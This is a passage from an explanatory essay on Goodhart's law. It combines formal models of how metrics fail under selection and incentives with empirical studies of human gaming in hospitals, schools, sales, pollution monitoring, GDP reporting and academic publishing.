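Net value peaks at b = 0.25. At b = 0.5 the company does no better than with no bonus, and above that it loses money. If it could count only the fault-finding, the best bonus would be b = 1. The clerk would then set a₁ to 1 and hurry nobody, and the net value would be 0.5, eight times the most the company can get with the distorted count. A worse metric therefore lowers both the best bonus rate and the net value the company can get.

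The true value in the table never falls, so a manager who compared service before and after the bonus would find a small improvement. The loss would be in the wage bill. But if hurrying did more damage, say 1.5 per unit, the true value would be −0.5b, and even the smallest bonus would make the service worse.

Amazon defended its AI metrics by pointing to their correlation with results, but under the model, such a correlation is weak evidence that a metric is safe to reward. The number of calls a clerk takes and the number of problems solved may rise and fall together for years only because some days are busier than others. That pattern has nothing to do with how many more calls the clerk can take by hurrying.

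*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car dealership managers, using two indicators of each metric's risk, two of its distortion and one of how easily a manager could manipulate it. The firms appeared to choose the best available metric on these grounds and base the most important bonus on it. If employers attach the largest bonuses to their best metrics, a simple comparison between firms could find the smallest gaps where the stakes are highest, even if raising the stakes at any one firm would widen its gap.

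Employers can also choose whom they hire. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) models a company that wants both profit and some benefit to society but can measure profit much better. The company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about the social benefit than its investors do. The investors can then reward him strongly for profit, and the reward only offsets his own preference. The same reward would distort the work of a manager who cared only about money, so the size of the gap depends on what the agent already wants as well as on the stakes.

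### High scores without cheating

The call-centre manager who dismissed her slowest clerks opened a gap by selection alone. A simple example shows how large such a gap can be. Suppose an applicant's score is her true ability plus an unrelated error, such as luck on the day, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Only about one applicant in 430 scores 4 or more. Because ability and luck vary equally, they contribute equally to a high score on average, so an applicant who scores exactly 4 has an expected ability of 2, and one who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1. The gap between score and expected ability therefore doubles as the score doubles, though nobody has cheated or tried to impress. An evaluator who picks the applicant with a score of 4 has still chosen well, because an ability of 2 is higher than that of about 98% of applicants,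 but she would be wrong to expect an ability of 4.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it is the most basic of their four variants. It is unavoidable with any inexact metric. In Manheim's example, height correlates with basketball skill, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a range that nobody studied when choosing the metric. Sometimes a formula fitted to ordinary cases is too simple, and its errors become large in extreme ones. Sometimes the relationship between the metric and the goal itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were built for, so their readings no longer match the damage as they did in lighter wind. In the call centre, clerks who take 45 calls a day may be better than those who take 35,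 but the same reasoning may not hold for a clerk who takes 90.

In causal Goodhart, the evaluator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. If an energy company builds many windmills at a site because its models predict strong wind there, the windmills may slow the wind. The policy-makers who restricted the sale of rings to reduce births made a similar mistake, because ring sales accompanied births but did not cause them.

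Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Hanoi's rat farmers are an example, because the city's reward for rat tails gave them a new reason to produce them. But an agent can exploit a metric even without a reward for a high score. If the agent attaches something they want to whatever inflates the score, the evaluator will select both together. For example, a manufacturer that knows hospitals choose scanners by image resolution could give its most profitable model more resolution than any doctor can use.

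These variants often occur together, and classifying them does not show how common each one is. The classification is useful mainly because the variants need different remedies. A company that replaced all its dishonest clerks would still have to deal with luck, untested extremes and its own misunderstandings of cause and effect.

### When errors are occasionally enormous

In the applicant example, picking higher scorers always brought better applicants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this depends on how often very large errors occur. They considered an evaluator who keeps only the top scorers, and asked whether a higher score still goes with a better outcome among those she keeps as she becomes more selective.

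If a metric's errors and the goal both follow a normal distribution, stricter selection on the metric keeps improving the outcome for a very long time, because huge errors are so rare that a very high score almost always requires real merit as well. Exponentially distributed errors are worse because large ones are less rare. If the goal also has a ceiling, stricter selection helps up to a point, after which scores keep rising but the expected outcome stays flat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

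Their strong Goodhart, in which further selection is harmful, can occur when the errors follow a power law, so that most are modest but a few are enormous. If the goal has a ceiling, the expected outcome improves at first as the evaluator becomes stricter, then drops sharply. This is because an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error, which a mediocre candidate can have almost as easily as an excellent one.

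An ordinary correlation does little to distinguish these situations. Suppose a metric has a 0.99 correlation with the goal across all candidates. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximations, if the errors are normally distributed, the score remains a useful guide until the evaluator keeps only about one candidate in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law, keeping fewer than the top 14% may already do harm.

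A metric can also become a better guide at the top of its range, if the goal takes enormous values more readily than the error does. Meta's heaviest AI user consumed about 400 times as many tokens as the average employee, which a bell curve would almost never produce. Whether the top of that leaderboard was worthless depends on whether wasted tokens or useful ones varied that much between employees.

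If the errors are unrelated to a candidate's quality, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass any given cut-off, so choosing by the metric can't be worse on average than choosing at random. It can be "harmful" only in the sense that choosing strictly can be worse than choosing less strictly. In the power-law case with a ceiling, the expected outcome eventually falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

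The evaluator can do worse than that only if the errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the most extreme errors, and the expected outcome falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The case is artificial, but gaming could produce a milder version, because people who can't earn a high score honestly often have the most to gain from faking one.

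They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever he has already seen. Their metric underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the metric gave him a satisfaction of only 986, while the best version gave 56,539. They chose the numbers themselves, so we can't infer from the simulation how often this happens, but it shows that picking the version with the highest score can give a very poor result even when the correlation is this high.

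### Unequal skill at gaming

Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik modelled deliberate gaming in *Muddled Information* (2019). People in their model differ in the score they would get if they behaved naturally and in how easily they can raise it. For example, universities want to know an applicant's natural score on an entrance test, but some families can afford coaching, and some applicants benefit from it more than others. Universities know this, so they discount the scores.

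A simple version of the model shows the effect of higher stakes. Suppose natural scores and gaming skill are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Let s be the stakes and w the weight that universities give to an extra point on the test. An extra point is then worth s × w to an applicant, and she inflates her score by s × w times her gaming skill. The total variance of the scores is 1 + s²w², where the 1 comes from natural differences and s²w² comes from gaming. Universities that understand this set w equal to the share of the variance that is natural, 1/(1 + s²w²).

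With no stakes, nobody inflates their score and w is 1. When the stakes are 2, w falls to 0.5, so half of the variation in scores reflects the natural differences the universities want to know about and half reflects skill at gaming. When the stakes are 10, w is 0.2, and four fifths of the variation reflects skill at gaming.

This result holds only if people differ in their ability to game the test. If everyone were equally good at it, they would all gain the same number of points, and universities could subtract them. The scores would all be too high but would still rank the applicants perfectly. So a rise in average scores is poor evidence that a test has stopped working, and researchers need to check whether the test still predicts who will do well.

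"Skill" in this model includes money for coaching and access to the records, and it can include a lack of scruples. Experiments have found that many people give up money to avoid lying, so an honest person behaves in the model like someone who finds gaming difficult. Raising the stakes may then favour the less honest, even if everybody's natural ability stays the same. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that universities correctly allow for inflated scores. An evaluator who took those scores at face value would do worse than Frankel and Kartik's calculation implies.

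### Complexity, and how much there is to lose

In all of these models, the modeller decides in advance how an agent can raise the score. John and colleagues consider how many ways there are likely to be. They propose that pressure towards proxy failure arises when the evaluator's feedback on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex, meaning that many causal routes lead to the proxy partly independently of the goal. They derive a broader hypothesis from the complexity condition, which is that the more complex the causes are, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal.

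John and colleagues have several reasons for believing this. Consequences become harder to predict as a system grows more complex, and the routes that bypass the goal often seem to take less effort. Random variation will eventually produce those routes, even without an intelligent search. Complex systems may also be more prone to extreme outcomes, in which case the problem with power laws would apply. But they acknowledge that their hypothesis "remains to be rigorously tested".

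Part of the argument that complexity widens the gap is close to certain. If an agent gains one more way to raise the score and loses none, the easiest way can't become harder. But a more complex system may also contain more honest ways to raise the score, and more people who would notice the dishonest ones. The ways to raise a score are also difficult to count. Anyone who looks for complexity after a scandal will always find some, so a fair test would have to rank systems by complexity before seeing how their metrics performed.

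The hypothesis is mainly about the complexity of the system, rather than the complexity of the agent's mind. An organism with no brain could have many routes to a proxy, while a clever factory worker whose employer tests every part he makes might have only one. Even if the hypothesis were confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether complex minds widen the gap, for example by inventing new routes.

Pressure does not always lead to failure, either. If evaluators raise the standard as fast as scores inflate, as can happen with school grades, the scores can stay informative. Some proxies are hard to fake because the goal directly causes them. Selection acting on the evaluator can also limit the gap.

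People discussing Goodhart's law on internet forums have also suggested that proxies do the most damage where the true value is already unusually high. They argue that pushing hard on a proxy changes the world in ways its designer never considered, and that when things are going unusually well, most unplanned changes make them worse.

One forum example can be adapted to a school with 20 hours to fill. An hour of drill is worth 1 and an hour of discussion is worth 2, but the head teacher measures only drill. The school starts with 2 hours of drill, 10 of discussion and 8 idle, for a total value of 22. She fills the idle hours with drill first, which raises the total to 30. After that, each extra hour of drill replaces an hour of discussion. When drill fills all 20 hours, the total has fallen to 20, although the metric has risen the whole time.

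The example partly supports the argument. If the head teacher pushes all the way, the school ends up at 20 wherever it began, so a school that started at 35 loses a lot and one that started at 5 gains. But this result depends on assuming a push so strong that the starting point no longer matters. It also concerns the harm to the goal more than the gap, since the school that started at 5 could have a badly misleading metric and still be better off. The loss in the example occurs because drill displaces discussion, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, so a school with plenty of idle hours could increase drill without losing any discussion.

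The forum argument is also hard to test. A hospital that has just had its best year will probably do worse the next year, with or without a target, because part of its success was luck. Researchers would need to compare hospitals that were doing equally well, only some of which received a target.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

Together, the models predict a wider gap under the following conditions. Testing any of these predictions requires a measure of the goal that the agents have no reason or opportunity to manipulate.

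- Higher stakes widen the gap when the metric stays the same. This would be wrong if organisations raised the reward for an imperfect metric and the independently measured outcome kept pace with the score.
- Rewarding one task harms another when the two compete for the same time or attention. Evidence that the unmeasured work regularly held up or improved in such jobs would count against this.
- The gap is wider where agents can raise the score cheaply without serving the goal, for instance by entering the data themselves. If so, taking the data entry away from them should narrow it. If it makes no difference, the prediction fails.
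- Higher stakes make a score worse at ranking people who differ in their ability to game it. A test that predicted later performance just as well after the stakes rose, among applicants with very unequal access to coaching, would contradict this.
- Where errors are occasionally enormous and the goal has a ceiling, the very highest scorers do worse than those somewhat below them. They should not turn out to be the best performers.
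- At equal stakes, metrics fail more in systems with more causal routes around the goal. Researchers would have to count the routes beforehand, and the hypothesis would be in trouble if simple and complex systems then showed similar gaps.

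## Traces of gaming in official and company records

Researchers can find gaming that nobody has reported or admitted by measuring how far a complete set of records departs from what it would look like if everyone had been honest. Working out what honest records would look like is the difficult part, because nobody ever sees them.

### Birth weights just below the line

Since 2003 German hospitals have received a fixed payment for each newborn baby they treat. The payment depends largely on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. In 2010 a surviving baby recorded at 1,490 grams brought a hospital over €13,000 more than one recorded at 1,510 grams, though their care should have cost almost the same. A midwife or doctor can write down a slightly lower weight without being caught, because babies normally lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days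 and nobody can check the figure afterwards.

Bunching is an unnatural pile-up of scores just on the rewarded side of a threshold. In *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology*, Jürges and Köberlein (2015) looked for it in German records of about 10 million births between 1996 and 2010. There is no natural reason for many more babies to weigh just under 1,500 grams than just over, but in 2008, 742 babies had a recorded weight between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519.

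If the true numbers in those two bands were equal, each would hold about 403 babies, which suggests that staff moved nearly 340 babies from the upper band to the lower one. But this rough estimate leaves out babies moved down from 1,520 grams or more. Jürges and Köberlein therefore fitted a smooth curve to the number of births at each weight, using births up to 200 grams away to calculate each point. Averaging over such a wide range flattens both the pile below a threshold and the hole above it, so the curve estimates how many births there would have been at each weight without the payment rule. They then subtracted this estimate from the recorded number of births in the 30 grams below the threshold. At 1,500 grams in 2008, the excess was 569 babies.

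From 2003 to 2010, the excess across all eight thresholds came to 12,133 babies and €114 million, or about €9,400 per baby. Counting weights within 10 grams below each threshold gives an excess of about 7,000 babies, and counting those within 50 grams gives about 15,000, although the larger figure probably includes weights that staff had rounded to the nearest 50 grams.

Rounding is also the main innocent explanation for the bunching. Midwives used to round many weights to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, so a baby of 1,490 grams often went into the records at 1,500, just above the line. As scales improved and rounding became rarer, the share of babies below the line would have risen even if everyone was honest. The same should then have happened at 700 or 1,300 grams, where the payment doesn't change, but the share below those weights stayed at around 40% throughout. Stillborn babies, whose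 weight doesn't affect what a hospital earns, showed no comparable change either. The payment rule probably didn't cause all of the bunching at 1,000 and 1,500 grams, though. Smaller pile-ups existed at those weights before 2003, when insurers still paid by the day, perhaps because hospitals wanted to report better survival rates for very small babies.

Staff were more likely to lower the recorded weights of babies born early for their weight, who usually need a longer stay. A hospital interested only in money would have had no reason to favour these babies, because it had to pay for their care whatever weight it recorded. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that staff found it easier to falsify a weight when the payment for the true weight looked too low for the baby's needs. Staff also lowered fewer weights among babies who were unlikely to survive. The hospital would probably have gained nothing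 by doing so, since it receives a small flat payment when a baby dies within four days.

Bunching also appears in very different workplaces. For example, waiting times in English emergency departments bunch at four hours, and query counts bunch at 200 under one company's quota for using AI.

### Answer sheets in Chicago

A teacher who changes her pupils' wrong answers to right ones after a test leaves different traces. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating in every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave on the city's annual multiple-choice tests between 1993 and 2000.

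The first sign was a class whose scores rose sharply one year and then barely grew, or fell, the next, as you would expect if the pupils hadn't learned the material. The second was an improbable set of answers, such as half the class giving the same answers to several hard questions in a row, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

Strange answers and strange swings in scores can each occur by chance, and in most classes the two were largely unrelated. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the share that also had strange score swings rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the ordinary classes to predict how often the two signs would coincide by chance in the suspicious ones, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes a year.

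An excellent teacher could also produce large gains, and if she spent months on fractions, her pupils might well give similar answers. In the spring of 2002 the Chicago schools let Jacob and Levitt test this explanation. They chose more than 100 classes based on that year's official test results, and the pupils took another version a few weeks later under conditions that kept teachers from interfering. The table gives the average reading gains since the previous spring, in points. The typical class in the city gained 14.3 points on the official test.

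| Classes | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes suspected of cheating lost their whole advantage, while those that seemed to have good teachers kept theirs. Good teaching seems unlikely to explain the first row. The second row may represent weak teachers who cheated to make a bad year look ordinary.

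The method misses a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets to give half the pupils in a class six extra correct answers, it caught fewer than 60% of the altered classes. They also left out teachers who seemed to have filled in blank answers at random at the end of a test, a practice they thought was quite common. The 4–5% estimate is therefore a minimum, and it covers only the crudest kind of cheating.

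### Software deals and the end of the quarter

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a large seller of business software that paid salespeople a higher commission rate as they sold more within a quarter. The salespeople could change when a real sale took place, so they had no need to falsify anything.

Suppose a saleswoman earns 5% on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything beyond that. If she closes a $1 million deal in March and another in April, she earns $50,000 on each. If she instead gives the second customer 10% off to sign in March, she earns $50,000 on the first deal and $90,000 on the second. The company pays her $40,000 more in commission and loses $100,000 in revenue.

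*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's study of nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much the salesperson would have gained or lost if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices when they had a financial reason to close a deal in that quarter. He estimated that this cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

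A software company might also time its discounts deliberately to win over customers who wait for bargains while charging impatient ones more. Larkin checked for this and ruled it out. A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry suggested instead that managers press everyone to close deals before the quarter ends. Salespeople can rarely give 30% discounts without a manager's approval, so managers probably did play a part, and they may have been gaming quarterly targets of their own. But general pressure would not easily explain why the discounts varied with each salesperson's own commission.

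Kwak, who used to work in the industry, points out that the scheme could still be worth having if it makes people work hard enough to cover the loss. Larkin's estimate measures the cost of one way of gaming the scheme, but not what the company would have earned by paying its salespeople differently.

### Checking pollution and growth from space

Odd patterns within the data revealed gaming in birth weights, answer sheets and sales records. Researchers can often make a more convincing case if they have a second measurement of the same thing, one that the agent can't influence.

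US counties that exceed federal limits on fine particles in the air face costly restrictions on industry. Daily sampling costs about twice as much as sampling every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let many monitors run one day in six, and has published each year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate the particles in the air around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6% more polluted on days without monitoring, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings for the previous month had been above the annual limit.

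Neither weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so there are few innocent explanations for the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants that have no legal limit. The gap also closed in places where the EPA's network lost a six-day site.

A county's status depends on all its factories together, and dozens of factories are unlikely to coordinate their emissions by themselves. Local governments, however, can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, officials were about 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain much of the gap, but it suggests that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

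This kind of gaming gave residents slightly cleaner air one day in six, though the EPA mistook that day for a typical one. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been measured and hardly changed on the others, so people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days without moving it to the rest of the week.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made a similar comparison for 2014 to 2020, but its results differed from Zou's. Pollution was about 9% higher on the off-days of monitors that ran one day in three, where Zou had found no clear gap, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. Results for monitors that ran one day in six were inconclusive. The two studies cover different years, and the inspectors' pollution measure combined satellite data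 with the monitors' own readings, which makes it less independent of the monitors than Zou's. The inspectors stressed that their results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site, but the EPA still agreed to restrict access to the calendar.

Daily air monitors have no scheduled days off, so gaps in their records could mean that somebody switches them off when the air is bad. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether monitors stop working on days when local governments expect bad air. In its own preliminary analysis, the EPA found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors were offline more often on highly polluted days. With so many monitors, some would show that pattern by chance.

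Air pollution readings in China were suspect because local officials, whose superiors judged them partly on air quality, had some control over the data until the government installed automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch, which happened on different dates in different cities. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed up. Campbell had noticed a similar jump in recorded thefts when Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police's bookkeeping.

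The air can't have become a third dirtier overnight in one city after another, so the 35% increase shows how wrong the old readings were. Some of the error may have been unintentional, because the new machines may have been more accurate than the old methods. Greenstone and colleagues describe the earlier information as "biased and imperfect".

A rise in the metric also didn't mean that China's air was getting worse. *China's War on Pollution*, by Greenstone, He and colleagues, reports that fine-particle pollution measured by the new network fell by about 40% in the five years after 2013, and that satellite data showed a similar decline.

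Richer places tend to be brighter at night, so economists can check official growth figures against satellite images of night lights. Luis Martínez did this for the years 1992 to 2013 in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democratic ones. He estimated that they overstated annual growth by about 35%, so a country that grew by 3% would report about 4%.

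Martínez found that the difference remained after he allowed for many ways in which the economies of authoritarian countries may differ from others. An oil exporter, for example, could grow quickly without becoming much brighter. The difference was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Poor countries can qualify for cheap international loans as long as their income stays below a limit, and the exaggeration appeared mainly in countries that had become too rich to qualify, a pattern that is difficult to explain by oil alone. Still, the estimate is an average across many governments, so it can't show that any particular one exaggerated. Night lights are also a useful check only because nobody rewards governments for them. If lenders began to do so, some governments would presumably install lights just to raise the measurement.

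### Citations and manufactured papers

Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish and how often other papers cite them. A researcher can raise her citation count by citing herself, or by agreeing with colleagues to cite one another.

In 2011, after a university reform, Italy introduced national rules that tied promotion to thresholds for publications and citations. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019), by Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich, measured the share of each country's citations that came from its own authors, and compared Italy with other large economies between 2000 and 2016. Italy's share began to rise unusually fast after the new rules.

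A country's researchers may cite one another more because they collaborate more, or because their work has improved. Joining more international teams could have raised Italy's count, because a citation from a colleague's paper could count as Italian even if most of that paper's authors were abroad. But Italy had a low rate of international collaboration compared with the other countries. The change also appeared across most fields, so a cause within one discipline is unlikely. Baccini and his colleagues think the best explanation is strategic citation by individuals and by groups who cite each other. Their evidence on timing is good, but it comes from one country that adopted one reform, and national totals can't be used to identify which citations were unnecessary.

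Other researchers buy places on the author lists of articles, which are often fabricated, from businesses known as paper mills. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues combined lists of suspected paper-mill articles, retractions and public complaints about published work. They estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the total number of scientific articles doubled about every 15 years.

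Some of that growth must come from better detection, since volunteers have become much better at spotting copied images and odd phrases. Better detection would not so easily explain what Richardson and colleagues found at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. Forty-five editors had handled about 1.3% of its articles but about 30% of those it later retracted. Some of them may have been careless, or have worked in fields where fraud is common, but more than half had written papers that journals later retracted. If some editors were cooperating with the sellers, they were undermining the journals' main safeguard against fraud.

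### Stakes, thresholds and access to the data

Several of these studies support the prediction that higher stakes lead to more gaming. Chicago raised the stakes in 1996, when it began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It soon began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Cheating increased sharply in weak classes but not in average or strong ones, which had less to fear. In a class well below average, the chance of cheating on any one test rose by about 0.4 percentage points under the first policy and 0.65 under the second, from an overall rate of 1.1%. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years, so the threat seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

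In the German data, staff falsified more weights where the payment jumped more, but only at the thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards. In 2010 the payment for a surviving baby changed by about €17,600 at 875 grams, more than at 1,500 grams. Yet Jürges and Köberlein estimate that over eight years staff shifted the recorded weights of only 114 babies across the 875-gram threshold, compared with 3,908 at 1,500 grams. More babies are born near 1,500 grams, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Jürges and Köberlein suspect that few people remembered the number 875. If they are right, a payment difference encourages falsification only to the extent that the people filling in the forms know about it.

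Thresholds give agents an unusually clear reason to alter a score, but they also make the alteration easy to find, so it is hard to tell whether they increase gaming overall. Jürges and Köberlein consider paying hospitals by a smooth formula, under which each gram of a baby's weight would change the payment a little. Staff could then gain slightly by recording a lower weight for any baby, and the total amount of gaming might be higher or lower than it is now. Either way, researchers would have no pile-up of weights just below a threshold to count.

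The evidence about who controls the data is more consistent. In Germany, the estimated rate of falsification was 25 percentage points higher when a specialist in newborn care was present at the birth, which usually meant the hospital would treat the baby itself and keep the payment. In Chicago, cheating was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Only third-grade teachers tested their own pupils, so something else about that grade may have contributed. China comes closest to a direct test, because the readings changed as soon as the government changed who produced them.

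People who can't alter the data may still be able to plan around them, even when the monitor is automatic. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that in 2017 Texas regulators gave a company pollution readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and that a news organisation later alleged the company had used them to time its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after a complaint.

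### Whether the goal suffered

All of these methods estimate how much people manipulated a metric, but few show how the manipulation affected the goal. German insurers overpaid for some babies' care. But Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann examined all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that babies whose recorded weight fell below a payment threshold did not receive a different amount or quality of care, so the false weights seem to have made little difference to the babies.

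Chicago's retest went further than most studies because it measured reading and maths again. Pupils in some suspected classes had learned only about half as much as usual. The retest can't show whether they would have learned more without the pressure to raise scores, since a poor teacher may have both taught badly and cheated. In China, people searched online for face masks and air filters more often once the pollution readings became accurate, which suggests that the earlier figures had left some of them less protected than they wanted. Greenstone and colleagues call the resulting harm plausible, but the searches don't measure anyone's health.

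Gaming that leaves accurate records may do more harm than the kind that is easiest to detect. German hospitals earn about €20,000 more for some small babies with serious complications if they keep them on a ventilator for 121 hours instead of 120. A doctor who prolonged the treatment for that reason would record the hours truthfully, and nobody could later prove that the last hour was unnecessary. Unlike a false birth weight, the extra hour could give the baby a serious infection. Jürges and Köberlein did not have the data to check whether doctors do this.

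## Natural experiments that also measured the real outcome

Signs of gaming in records seldom show whether a metric did more harm than good, because that requires a separate measure of the goal. Bevan and Hood point out in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) that when a hospital reports meeting a target, the public cannot tell from the figure whether the hospital has improved, neglected other work or hidden a failure.

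Researchers also need a comparison. If deaths fall after a hospital adopts a target, they might have fallen anyway because of better drugs. Economists call it a natural experiment when a policy reaches some people before others for reasons that have little to do with how they were doing. Suppose a company's northern branches change a target in July and its southern branches do not. Northern sales then rise from 100 to 110, and southern sales from 100 to 104. Northern sales would probably have reached about 104 without the change, so the change added about 6, not 10. This estimate is only right if sales in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so researchers check whether they did before July.

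### Four hours in the emergency department

In 2000 the British government announced that emergency departments in England would have to admit patients, send them home or transfer them to another hospital within four hours of their arrival. From 2001 it also rated each of the National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, from zero to three stars every year. Chief executives of trusts that missed key targets could lose their jobs.

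The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence that hospitals had achieved some of this by gaming. The distribution of waiting times peaked at four hours. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay those ambulances in reaching other people. Under another target, emergency patients had to get a bed within 12 hours of admission, and hospitals turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways.

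According to official figures, hospitals saw 96% of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. Some patients may have misremembered or counted from a different moment. But the survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, so waits had also improved by patients' own accounts.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* treats a difference between UK countries as a natural experiment. Every country had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but only England backed it with published ratings. In the year to March 2000, one of 17 English services with comparable data beat the target. Five years later 14 did, and the worst reached 71% of calls in time. The Welsh service stayed at about 50% between 2001 and 2004.

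A third of English ambulance services had "corrected" some of their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Taking a minute off the times of calls that just missed the target could explain only part of such a large difference. But services also had some freedom over which calls they labelled life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported progress in English health care was genuine.

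*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examines deaths among emergency department patients in the years after the target for length of stay had fully taken effect. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed its weekly target was fined $300 for each patient who stayed too long, compared with the average of $140 it earned for treating a patient. Departments had computer systems that tracked every patient, and a medical student complained that after three hours a patient's name "lights up like a Christmas tree".

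The target applied to every English hospital at once, and there are no systematic records of waiting times before 2004, so Gruber and colleagues could not compare hospitals with and without the target, or waits before and after it. They instead compared the spike in departures just before four hours with a smooth curve, much as Jürges and Köberlein did with birth weights, to estimate how many patients hospitals had hurried and by how much. Patients affected by the target left 21 minutes sooner on average. Those who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner.

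Patients who stay longer may be sicker, so Gruber and colleagues could not simply compare death rates on either side of the four-hour mark. Suppose 100 patients would have left just before four hours anyway, and 4 of them would have died within 30 days. The target adds 50 patients who would otherwise have stayed longer, and 3 of them would have died. If hurrying makes no difference, 7 of these 150 patients should die. If only 6 do, the target has cut deaths by about 14%. These patient counts are invented, but 14% is the reduction the researchers estimated among the affected patients. For deaths within a year, the reduction was 3%, partly because many more patients had died by then in any case.

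The calculation assumes that hospitals did not choose to hurry patients who were unusually likely to survive. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference in the recorded characteristics of hurried patients and others, but doctors notice much at the bedside that is not in the records.

The target distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted patients they would otherwise have sent home. These extra patients used hardly any resources on the wards, so their admissions look like a way to end the timed wait. The government still had to pay for them, and its inpatient payments to hospitals rose by roughly 5%.

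Evidence from Gruber and colleagues suggests that the target reduced deaths by shortening waits rather than by increasing admissions. The target's effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but its effect on deaths did not. Its effects on deaths and waiting times both varied with how ill the patients were. Most of the reduction in deaths was also among patients with conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

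Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. It was observational, and patients who are hard to diagnose may both wait longer and die more often.

Much of the spike at four hours seems to have come from staff hurrying patients who benefited from it, even though the spike looks like a sign of a failed metric. Falsified times could not have saved anyone. However, the estimate does not cover everyone the target might have harmed, such as people waiting for ambulances that were queuing outside hospitals, or people whose operations were cancelled.

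### Penalties for readmissions

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, announced in 2010 that it would penalise hospitals if too many of their patients were readmitted within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012 and first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They can now reach 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments. In fiscal 2018, eight in ten of the hospitals subject to the programme were penalised, for a total of $564 million, according to Healthcare Dive.

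A readmission can mean that a hospital sent a patient home too soon or without proper instructions, but it can also be what a sick person needs. Reported readmission rates fell after the announcement, and researchers have argued about how much of the fall was real and whether it led to more deaths.

Raw readmission rates would be unfair to hospitals with frail patients, so Medicare adjusts the rates for the illnesses that hospitals record. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients come back, and a formula based on their recorded illnesses predicts 20. The next year the hospital treats very similar patients but records more illnesses for each, so the formula predicts 22. If the number who come back stays at 20, the adjusted rate still falls by 9%.

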